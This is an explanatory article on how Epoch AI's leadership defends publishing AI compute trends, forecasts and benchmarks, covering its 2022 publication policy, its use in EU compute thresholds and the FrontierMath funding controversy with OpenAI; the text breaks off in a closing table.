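# How Epoch AI's leadership defends publishing research on AI trends and forecasts

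## Epoch AI's founding and its first rule on what to publish

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence and publishes forecasts based on that data. Its databases record how much computing power developers use to train AI models and which chips and data centres they run. It also tracks how models score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing what models can do. Most of this work is public. Some people who see advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, think the work adds to the danger through acceleration, making advanced AI arrive sooner whether or not anyone intends that. They argue that it shows investors how much money is at stake, shows developers which bottlenecks to work on, and gives developers hard benchmarks to aim for. Epoch's co-founder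 and chief executive, Jaime Sevilla, responds that public evidence leads to better decisions, that companies already know much of what Epoch publishes, and that Epoch as an organisation takes no side on whether AI should advance faster.

Much of Epoch's early work was about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla put the largest systems of the day at around 10^24 FLOP. AI models improve with scaling, which means using more compute, more data and larger models. Legislators can also write a compute threshold into law, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties. Most of the dispute arises because the same compute figures are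 useful to both regulators and people deciding whether to pay for a bigger model.

### From spare-time project to organisation

Sevilla started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find nobody systematically tracking trends in the field. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a TIME profile, reports that Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, who had once heard Sevilla give a talk at his school, spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers and recording the compute and data used for each significant model. Sevilla then paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. Their paper on compute trends was published in early 2022 and spread quickly online. At a retreat that April, the volunteers decided to form an organisation, and they chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll.

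The founding money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $1,960,000, awarded in June 2022 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was the fiscal sponsor. In its impact report for 2022, Epoch counted 13 staff, the equivalent of nine full-time, and mentioned no other grant. Coefficient Giving has remained by far the largest donor. Its grants listed in Epoch AI's *Support us* total about $48 million by October 2026, almost half of it from a single grant that month. Epoch's start was thus funded by a programme concerned with AI risk, which helps to explain why critics judge Epoch by its effect on that risk.

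Epoch launched publicly on 27 June 2022 with a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the gravest dangers. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a founding team of seven. Sevilla became director, and Tamay Besiroglu, who left in 2025 to start the company Mechanize, became associate director. The other five were Villalobos, Anson Ho, Lennart Heim, Eduardo Infante-Roldán and Marius Hobbhahn. The team planned to gather data on two decades of machine learning and to build forecasting models with tools from economics and statistics. They would use the trends they found as inputs to the models, and use the models to work out which trends deserved attention.

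The founders aimed to "clarify when and how TAI capabilities will be developed". TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to inform grant-makers, policy-makers and technical researchers, who needed answers on timing to make strategic decisions. A footnote in the website version, Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, suggests that by technical researchers they meant people working on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It links to an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the speed of the transition to advanced AI is highly relevant to alignment. The founders did not promise in the announcement to slow AI down or to reduce existential risk.

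### How the mission statement changed

In its impact report for 2022, Epoch still aimed to "enable better governance" of the economic transition that AI would bring, partly by studying which levers can influence AI progress. By June 2025 the wording was broader. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla said the mission was to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, for a broad audience that includes policy experts, journalists and AI developers. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* (2026) describes the mission as improving society's understanding of the "drivers, progress, and impact" of AI, from a position neutral to any specific agenda. Epoch AI's *For press* describes the organisation as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit".

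Epoch's mission no longer includes transformative AI, or governance as a goal in its own right, although Epoch still considers informing governments an important part of its work. For the argument about acceleration, it matters more that Epoch now lists developers among its readers. In 2022 one could say that AI companies might merely happen to see work meant for other people, but that description no longer fits after 2025.

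Epoch's research has changed less than the way its leaders describe it. Epoch still collects data, releases most of it and uses it to build forecasts, and it has added benchmarks and evaluations of models. Its leaders still argue that people who know more about AI will make better decisions about it. But the founders made that claim about three kinds of decision-maker with some reason to prepare for AI, and Sevilla now makes it about society as a whole, "on average". The broader claim is harder to defend, because a forecast that informs a grant-maker who funds safety research sooner can also inform an investor who pays for a larger data centre. Sevilla accepts this to a degree, and wrote in 2025 that he would not agree with every decision that Epoch's work informs.

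### The publication rule of June 2022

Two days after the launch, a forum user writing as "ofer" asked how Epoch decided which analyses to carry out and how to communicate them. The commenter thought that forecasts of transformative AI could do a great deal of good, including through publication, but could also get many people excited about scaling up models, which might be counterproductive. One example was the coverage in The Economist that the founders had proudly linked to, which showed their work under the words "The blessings of scale".

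Those words are the heading of a chart in The Economist's *Huge "foundation models" are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022), a long briefing that also covers concerns about bias, concentrated power and models "going rogue". The chart plots the estimated compute of AI training runs from 1950 to 2022, and the volunteers' paper is one of its two sources. The commenter had described this accurately and did not claim that the article did net harm. The example shows only that Epoch could publish neutral numbers and an editor elsewhere could decide the tone of their presentation.

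Sevilla answered the same day with what he called Epoch's current publication policy. It worked as follows.

1. When someone announces an intention to publish a paper or blog post, any member of staff can object.
2. The staff discuss the objection. If they conclude that publication would do harm, and that the harm outweighs the benefits, they do not publish.
3. If they cannot agree, they ask some of their "trusted partners" for advice.
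4. Epoch shares some of its unpublished work privately, case by case.

Under this policy, Epoch publishes by default unless someone objects. Staff may release a paper they agree will do some harm if they expect it to do more good. Sevilla did not list kinds of harm or say how to weigh them against benefits. He also did not name the partners or explain who decides if their advice is also divided. This looseness may be harmless in a team of seven founders, and Sevilla presented flexibility as one of the policy's merits. The policy also allows private sharing, so a forecast that seems too exciting for the public can still reach, say, a grant-maker.

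Another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often staff had objected, and how often their objections had led to major changes or a decision not to publish. Sevilla replied on 1 July that he recalled three in-depth conversations about particular products, none of which had led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three cases in which the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article because the team might not want to draw attention to a topic. Stein-Perlman had expected this, and found it odd that the stated policy applied so late, after someone had written the piece, and that its remedy was not to publish. Sevilla agreed that most such discussions would probably end in edits.

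So the formal rule had stopped nothing by then, and any restraint came from staff judgement at an earlier stage. This is weak evidence either way, because Sevilla was counting from memory and Epoch had existed as an organisation for about two months. The objection procedure may have had no effect because the staff had already weeded out the risky topics, or because people who had joined a group to publish trends seldom saw a reason not to, and three conversations are too few to show which.

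Sevilla had downvoted Stein-Perlman's question. He explained that he wanted to discourage further discussion, and that asking organisations about secret projects is bad policy because an organisation that has one might have to lie. He then decided that he was overthinking it and withdrew the votes. His point about secrecy is valid, and it applies to any policy for information hazards, the risks of harm from spreading true information. If such a policy works, the best evidence for it is the withheld material, which outsiders cannot see.

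No such rule appears in Sevilla's 2025 essay, or in the mission statement, commitments, and answers about funding and partners on Epoch's website in 2026. The nearest thing is a commitment to publish openly. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* said that Epoch defaults to publishing "all our research"; by December, Epoch had removed the word "all". Epoch now gives different reasons for keeping work private, chiefly client confidentiality, such as when governments seek advice on sensitive topics. Its stated test for projects that may speed up AI is whether their primary purpose is public understanding. This test differs from the weighing of harms that Sevilla described in 2022, though staff may still raise objections about harm internally.

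### The argument that companies need no encouragement

Half an hour after setting out the policy, Sevilla wrote in a second reply that he wished more people, especially in AI, would think about how publications can do harm. But he thought effective altruists and people in AI safety had gone too far towards silence. He argued that talk about scaling was unlikely to "goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because their incentives were already huge, and that people concerned with safety would benefit from seeing the best guesses of those who spend the most time on the subject. He added that Epoch still had a responsibility to be mindful of harm, and that he was arguing only for somewhat more openness.

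This argument concerns counterfactual effect, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would train the same model in the same month whether or not Epoch publishes a chart, the chart has not accelerated that company.

For that to hold, the companies must already know what Epoch would tell them. Sevilla did not state this assumption in 2022, but in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, he described much of Epoch's work as "already internally known within companies". There is good evidence that they knew the broad trend. Lohn and Musser (2022) point out in *AI and Compute* that researchers at OpenAI had drawn attention to the growth of training compute in 2018 and tried to measure it. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that Epoch's two methods for estimating compute came from that OpenAI work. Heavy investment in AI was also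 already under way. American venture capitalists put a record $115 billion into AI companies in 2021, according to figures in The Economist, and executives at the chip designer Nvidia were already talking about models that would cost $1 billion to train.

The claim that AI companies already know what Epoch publishes is weaker for its more detailed findings, and some of Sevilla's own remarks count against it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, cited Philip Tetlock's research showing that people who work hard at predicting geopolitical events do about as well as intelligence analysts with classified information. He asked whether Epoch might likewise understand AI trends better than the AI companies do. Sevilla said that it did to some extent, because companies look at the trees while Epoch looks at the forest. If so, the companies do not already know everything Epoch publishes. In the same conversation,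 Sevilla granted that the work may speed up AI "to an extent", since a better understanding of AI helps people build it, but he doubted that it was critical to what the companies were doing.

Sevilla's reply dealt with major companies, but investors, smaller developers and governments that want their own AI industry also read Epoch. The argument that publication is harmless therefore also assumes that these readers' reactions add little to the pace of AI. This assumption is empirical too, and much harder to check. It also fits poorly with how Epoch has since described its own usefulness. In the 2025 essay, Sevilla called up-to-date data on AI trends "crucial for decisions in investments, governance and elsewhere", and the clients that Epoch AI lists include Sequoia Capital Global Equities, for research on scaling trends in 2025, and a unit of the investment firm Bridgewater. Paying clients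 presumably expect to use what they buy, but that would not necessarily make AI arrive sooner, because a fund can trade shares on a forecast without causing anyone to build more chips.

The defence depends mostly on this premise about other readers. If Sevilla is right that the companies knew the trends and hardly anyone outside them did, then the people who learn something from Epoch are mostly outsiders, and the good Epoch hopes to do depends on their being able to affect what happens with AI. Some outsiders can presumably use the data to build AI faster, so the defence requires that they have less effect than those who use it to prepare for AI or govern it. Nobody in the 2022 thread offered evidence on whether they do.

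How bad a speed-up is depends on one's view of the risks and on what people would do with the extra time, so even a good measurement of the speed-up wouldn't settle the question. When asked about this in 2024, Sevilla called himself "very confused". He said that some days he woke up thinking that going slowly would be better for society, and other days that AI development should go a bit faster.

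## Compute and data trends: the argument for public evidence and who uses it

Sevilla's June 2025 essay *What is Epoch?* explains how public data helps most of Epoch AI's readers, whom his 2022 reply about companies' incentives had left out. He wrote that, by default, a few people working closely with the technology would hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists, people in other industries and researchers outside the AI companies would have a limited, outdated view. Epoch publishes so that more of them have a clear picture and, on average, make better decisions.

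The argument depends largely on the claim that the leading companies already know the trends. Suppose a company has fixed the budget for its next model, and a regulator will hear of the model only when it goes on sale. The regulator would learn a good deal from a public estimate of the trend, while the company would learn almost nothing. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could accept this and want Epoch to publish more, because the regulator would gain time to prepare without the company changing its plans.

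In the 2024 interview with AXRP, Sevilla said leading labs had become more reluctant to share details of their models. He thought the world would be better off if they disclosed the resources they used, though he granted that such figures are useful to competitors "to some extent". This complicates the argument for publishing, because a lab knows its own training runs but not its rivals', so OpenAI may also learn something when Epoch estimates the compute behind a Google model.

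At least one leading lab has also used a method that it developed with Epoch. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) quotes Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying that the lab used a technique from a joint paper to understand its internal models, and that this supported "a wide variety of decision-making". The technique puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Shah's colleagues were also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, so it may well help with safety, but the lab also gained a tool that it did not already have.

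Some outsiders could see the trend without Epoch. Filan, AXRP's host, recalled a story about the coming years that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021, before Epoch existed. In it, the best model of 2024 takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is also Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. This may have been a lucky guess, but if careful outsiders can extrapolate the trend unaided, Epoch's publications do less good than the argument implies and also less harm.

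### From 123 models to a count of the world's chips

The volunteers' early 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), is still Epoch's historical baseline. It covers 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952, compared with 15 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The volunteers estimated each system's training compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. A straight line means a constant doubling time.

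| Period | Models | Number in sample | Doubling time | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The early rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up when deep learning took off around 2010. The large-scale trend is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose its 16 models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off. They warned that its slower growth might be noise, and said they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models. By 2024, Sevilla put growth at about fourfold a year for notable models, or a doubling every six months, and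 at a similar rate for the very largest. The slower growth therefore does not seem to have lasted.

These differences matter for planning. OpenAI's analysis had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, and a later one more than two years. The largest training run would grow about 200,000-fold in five years if compute doubled every 3.4 months, but about 67-fold if it doubled every 9.9 months. An outsider who read both earlier analyses in 2021 could still have had little idea how soon a given amount of compute would become ordinary. The paper narrowed that range. This supports Sevilla's argument better than the fact that compute was growing, which OpenAI had already published.

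Estimating compute became harder as companies stopped giving details. For Gemini Ultra, Epoch guessed how many chips Google had and how long it had trained the model. It also compared the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knew. The two methods gave similar answers, but Sevilla told AXRP that the result could be off by a factor of five.

Epoch now counts chips and data centres as well as models. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's total at more than 15 million in early 2026, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the newest figures,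 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An older measure from Epoch AI, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. These figures can't show whether China's share fell, because the older measure came from a list of known computing clusters and the newer one comes from customs and production data. Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China has. Ownership is also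 concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Probably no single AI company could have produced this picture from its own records, so some of it is likely new to the industry as well as to the public.

### What a regulator can learn from a compute estimate

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, and so to be one that may pose a systemic risk, unless shown otherwise. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack.

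A simple rule gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. Leading models in early 2025 seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With that much data, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

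6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The line falls at about 111 billion parameters.

An example in the Commission's guidelines for providers fits the same rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. For another model, the guidelines calculate compute from hardware use, with 370,000 hours on H100 chips coming to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies each chip ran at about half its top speed, the kind of assumption an outside estimator has to make.

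A regulator can therefore tell from a developer's plans, before training begins, whether a model is likely to cross the threshold. Trend data also helps the regulator estimate how long the threshold will stay useful. If the training compute of a developer's largest model grows fourfold a year, it goes from 6.3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about four months. A threshold that covers a handful of models when legislators write it will soon cover many more unless someone raises it.

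Training compute alone does not show what a model can do. Sevilla told AXRP that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could use about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, to match a model trained at the threshold a year earlier. Caputo objects more broadly that companies increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer, which a law based on training compute may miss. The compute estimates are also uncertain. A factor of five either way puts Gemini Ultra between 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so at the low end it only just reaches the threshold. Regulators can use Epoch's figures to decide which developers to question, but they need the developers' own records to settle close cases.

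### Use by governments

Governments cite Epoch. The European Commission's questions and answers on the AI Act cite it for the claim that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to chart computing clusters and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. Neither case shows that Epoch's work changed an official's decision. The Commission used the cost estimate to explain a threshold that was already law.

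Governments have also asked Epoch for advice. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch had partnered repeatedly with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "to inform their policy decisions". Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for the department in 2024/25 and technical consultations in 2026 for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The impact report for 2025 also lists the UK AI Security Institute, and briefings for members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the UK's AI directorate. These are all Epoch's own accounts, and none names a decision that the advice changed, perhaps partly because of client confidentiality.

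The best official evidence comes from the European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts on general-purpose AI between September 2024 and June 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), one of the pool's studies, by Erben, Negele, Lennart Heim and Sevilla, recommends using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. It also suggests that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a training run, and that regulators review the threshold regularly.

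The European Commission (2025) states that the experts' work informed its guidelines on which providers have obligations under the Act. This goes beyond citation because it connects work that Sevilla co-wrote to a document officials use. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. However, the statement covers all six studies produced by the expert pool, and it does not say what the guidelines would have looked like without the one Sevilla co-wrote. Erben and colleagues also note that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. The recommendations are therefore those of Sevilla and his co-authors, not of Epoch, which says that it makes no policy recommendations.

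None of this supports the stronger claim that Epoch's data determined the legal thresholds. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP cannot have come from the study, because the Act had already been in force for a month when the expert pool started. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sevilla told AXRP he had a "big suspicion" that officials had looked at Epoch's data when they chose that number, but he did not know exactly how they chose it. No known official document confirms his suspicion.

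### Investors, weaker developers and rival governments

Sevilla's essay is also meant to inform the decisions of investors, who, like regulators, see only part of what the labs are doing and see it late. Some of Epoch's research could plausibly encourage investors to spend more on AI. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that the likely bottlenecks to scaling could probably be overcome. Epoch's economic model, GATE, illustrates how AI could bring explosive growth, with more than a fifth of annual economic output reinvested in AI.

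Epoch's figures reach financial readers beyond the investment firms that pay it for research. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, states that the United States controls about 75% of "global frontier AI compute" and China 15%, crediting Epoch and the Federal Reserve. The shares match Epoch's for May 2025, which described known computing clusters, and the newsletter leaves out the Federal Reserve's warning about the Chinese data. The bank presented the figures with more confidence than the data justified, but nothing in the newsletter shows that a client then invested more.

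There is no known direct evidence that Epoch's trend data made anyone invest more in AI, or sooner. The large movements in spending have other likely causes. Epoch AI links the surge of 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. When spending grows that fast, any influence from a few charts would be very hard to detect. The evidence of benefit has a similar gap, since citations and briefings do not show that decisions changed. A mention by the Commission is not good proof of better policy, for the same reason that a mention in a bank's newsletter is not good proof of acceleration.

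Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, which works on AI policy, told Epoch that a report on Germany's compute strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's cluster database and had informed conversations with senior policymakers. A government that wants its own AI industry and learns from such data how far behind it is may decide to regulate what others build, or to build more itself. Building more could add to AI acceleration even if the leading labs learned nothing from the data.

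Epoch's work on China could help both sides of the contest over chips. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. Export-control officials could use it to decide where to look, but smugglers could also learn which records might expose them. Another Epoch report projects that Huawei's output of AI compute could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei presumably knew that memory was a problem, so American officials probably learn more from the projection than Chinese officials do. It is harder to judge the effect on smaller developers, who may not know which obstacles the leading developers have already found a way around.

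### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Sevilla has pointed out that two of the most widely read AI forecasts rely on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both. One is "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. According to Kannegieter (2024), a critic of the essay, it argues that AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people could arrive by 2027, that the free world's survival is at stake, and that it matters greatly who reaches superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner later gave Epoch $200,000 towards a pilot for a new benchmark.

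"AI 2027" is an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Epoch lists the scenario's forecast of how fast that would happen among the notable uses of its research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario as a warning, and in a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they say "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, has since used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to set the recent rate of software progress in a newer forecasting model.

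People who draw such different lessons probably wouldn't use the same source if they thought it was slanted. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that "all camps" trust it highly, at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Epoch chose which survey answers to print, but the two forecasts independently support Olvera's point.

The two forecasts could also affect the pace of AI. An essay about who will build advanced AI first can persuade a government to spend more on AI. A warning that AI will soon transform the world can persuade a legislator to act, but it can also persuade an investor that there is money to be made. These effects don't necessarily cancel out just because the forecasters disagree. Nobody has measured how much either forecast changed what its readers did, or how much of that change depended on Epoch's numbers.

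## The claim of neutrality on AI progress and the FrontierMath benchmark

In the June 2025 essay, Epoch AI said it is officially "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, a question that divides its staff as it does people in AI generally. It does not claim that its work leaves the pace of AI unchanged. It will take on projects that advance AI or slow it down, as long as their "primary purpose is to advance the public understanding of AI". Its "Support us" page repeated this position almost word for word in 2026.

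Sevilla also acknowledged in the essay that many of Epoch's projects "may help advance the state of the art". He mentioned a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI, studies of the bottlenecks to scaling, and research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. He gave no example of a project that might slow AI down.

### What the primary-purpose rule permits

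Under this rule, Epoch should turn down a project whose main aim is to help a company build a better model, but it may accept one that helps the company just as much if the main aim is to inform the public. Philosophers who think it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect usually add that the good must be large enough to justify the harm. Unlike Epoch's 2022 publication policy, the primary-purpose rule has no such test.

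The rule still has some force. An organisation that wants the public to understand AI will usually publish its results, and it has little reason to sell a company thousands of practice problems for training. But Epoch also prefers partners who make important decisions that affect the course of AI. This makes sense if the goal is to inform those decisions, but it also leads Epoch towards the clients who can do most to change the pace of AI, and Epoch has no stated preference about whether that pace should rise or fall.

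Epoch claims to be neutral in two senses: it isn't trying to make AI arrive sooner or later, and it doesn't tell governments what to do. It does not claim that AI would arrive at the same time without its work, and Sevilla's remark about the state of the art comes close to denying this. Evidence that a project sped up AI would therefore not contradict Epoch's claim of neutrality, but that claim does not answer the criticism that the project sped up AI.

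Epoch AI says that it does not lobby, advocate any stance on AI policy or make policy recommendations, but that it may point out what a policy would do. It gives the example of a law with a compute threshold. Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would affect, and add that keeping the law's scope limited will require a higher threshold.

That is a conditional statement, and lawmakers have to supply the goal themselves. But the same trends support a different conditional statement. If lawmakers want to keep covering every model above a given level of ability, they will have to lower the threshold as better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Both statements are true, and a legislator who reads only one may come away with a definite idea of what to do. Whether the advice is neutral therefore depends on which consequences Epoch chooses to point out. The rule applies only to the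 organisation, and Epoch encourages its staff to give their own opinions, so Sevilla's views on the pace of AI are not Epoch's.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

Epoch's best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, is a hard case for the rule because a leading AI company paid for it and received most of the contents. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems, each with a short answer that a computer can check, such as a whole number. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The original 300 problems, in Tiers 1 to 3, range from advanced undergraduate work to early research. Epoch added 50 harder research problems in 2025 as Tier 4. A model can reason at length and run code, but it gets a point only for a correct final answer.

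The scores seem to reflect mathematical knowledge and accurate calculation more than creativity. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compared a Google model's results with the problem authors' ratings. The model did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). The need for creativity made much less difference (−0.09). Epoch AI's researchers suggested that a model may need to invent less when it knows more of the literature.

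OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, states that Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI received all the problems and most of the solutions, while Epoch withheld the solutions to a set of about 50 problems that it was still finishing. Later in 2025, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems, as well as 30 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Most other developers had only twelve public samples.

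The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2% for o3, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed still did not know who had paid. In January a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to this. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and were told not even to email about the problems, so most of them apparently assumed that only Epoch would have the questions.

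Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI later described a narrower restriction, saying it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and the details of the deal. Even then, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, which was the fact most likely to affect whether they took part.

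Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that Epoch had been wrong to disclose its relationship with OpenAI only to contributors who explicitly asked. He also granted that OpenAI's special access had "diminished confidence" in the results for its models.

Some of that doubt was about cheating. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3 at all. Results on Tier 4 allow a rough check for memorisation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 private problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI. The model solved a quarter of the withheld problems and about a tenth of the 28 that OpenAI had received. If it had memorised solutions, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had received. The numbers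 are small, though, and they can't show whether OpenAI used the problems in some other way.

### How a hard benchmark helps a developer

A chart of compute trends can help a company plan its budget, while a benchmark can be used repeatedly in its research. For example, researchers might train two small models that differ in one detail of the method, run both on the same problems, keep the method that scores higher, and try the next idea. Commenters on LessWrong argued that most improvement comes from this sort of loop. They thought it mattered that OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it liked, because a single score from Epoch for each finished model would have been much less useful. One added that the written solutions might help a company grade a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

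It is uncertain how much this helped OpenAI, and there is no known public evidence that OpenAI improved a model this way. FrontierMath may have been too hard to be much use at first. A model that scores 2% on 247 problems solves about five, so researchers could hardly tell a small improvement from luck, and small experimental models would presumably have done even worse. The benchmark would have become more useful for measuring improvement as scores rose towards the middle of the range.

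OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians itself. One commenter put the cost of the benchmark at between $400,000 and $2 million, which is little for a leading lab. But some mathematicians might have refused to work for OpenAI, or charged it more than they charged a nonprofit. If so, Epoch's reputation got OpenAI work that it could not easily have bought, and the failure to disclose the funding bears on whether Epoch sped up AI progress as well as on whether it was honest.

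Sevilla wrote that Epoch built FrontierMath to clarify how far AI can solve "novel and difficult reasoning problems". The public did learn from it. One of the Tier 4 mathematicians recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people at the launch expected scores to stay below 5%, but that scores were between 10% and 25% within months. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 by June 2026.

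However, for about a year and a half, FrontierMath gave the public too low an estimate of AI's mathematical ability. An audit in 2026 led Epoch to correct 135 of the 350 problems and remove 12 more, together 42% of the total. Scores then rose for all the models, though their ranking changed little.

People who agreed about the harm still disagreed about whether the benchmark was worth it. One LessWrong commenter, after explaining how FrontierMath could help OpenAI, guessed that informing the world did more good than speeding up AI progress did harm. Another gave that view less than a 15% chance of being right, and later added that the information would do less good if Epoch avoided talking publicly about AI risks. Under the primary-purpose rule, Epoch doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

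### The promises of June 2025 and the benchmarks of 2026

In the essay, Sevilla promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them, for example by publishing a benchmark or offering access to any company for a fee. Epoch also planned to tell all contributors about funding proactively and to name the funders of any benchmark it released.

| Benchmark | Problems | Owner | Access for AI companies | Support disclosed |
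|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, corrected in June 2026 | 338, all but 12 private | OpenAI, for the problems it commissioned | OpenAI alone has part of the private set | OpenAI |
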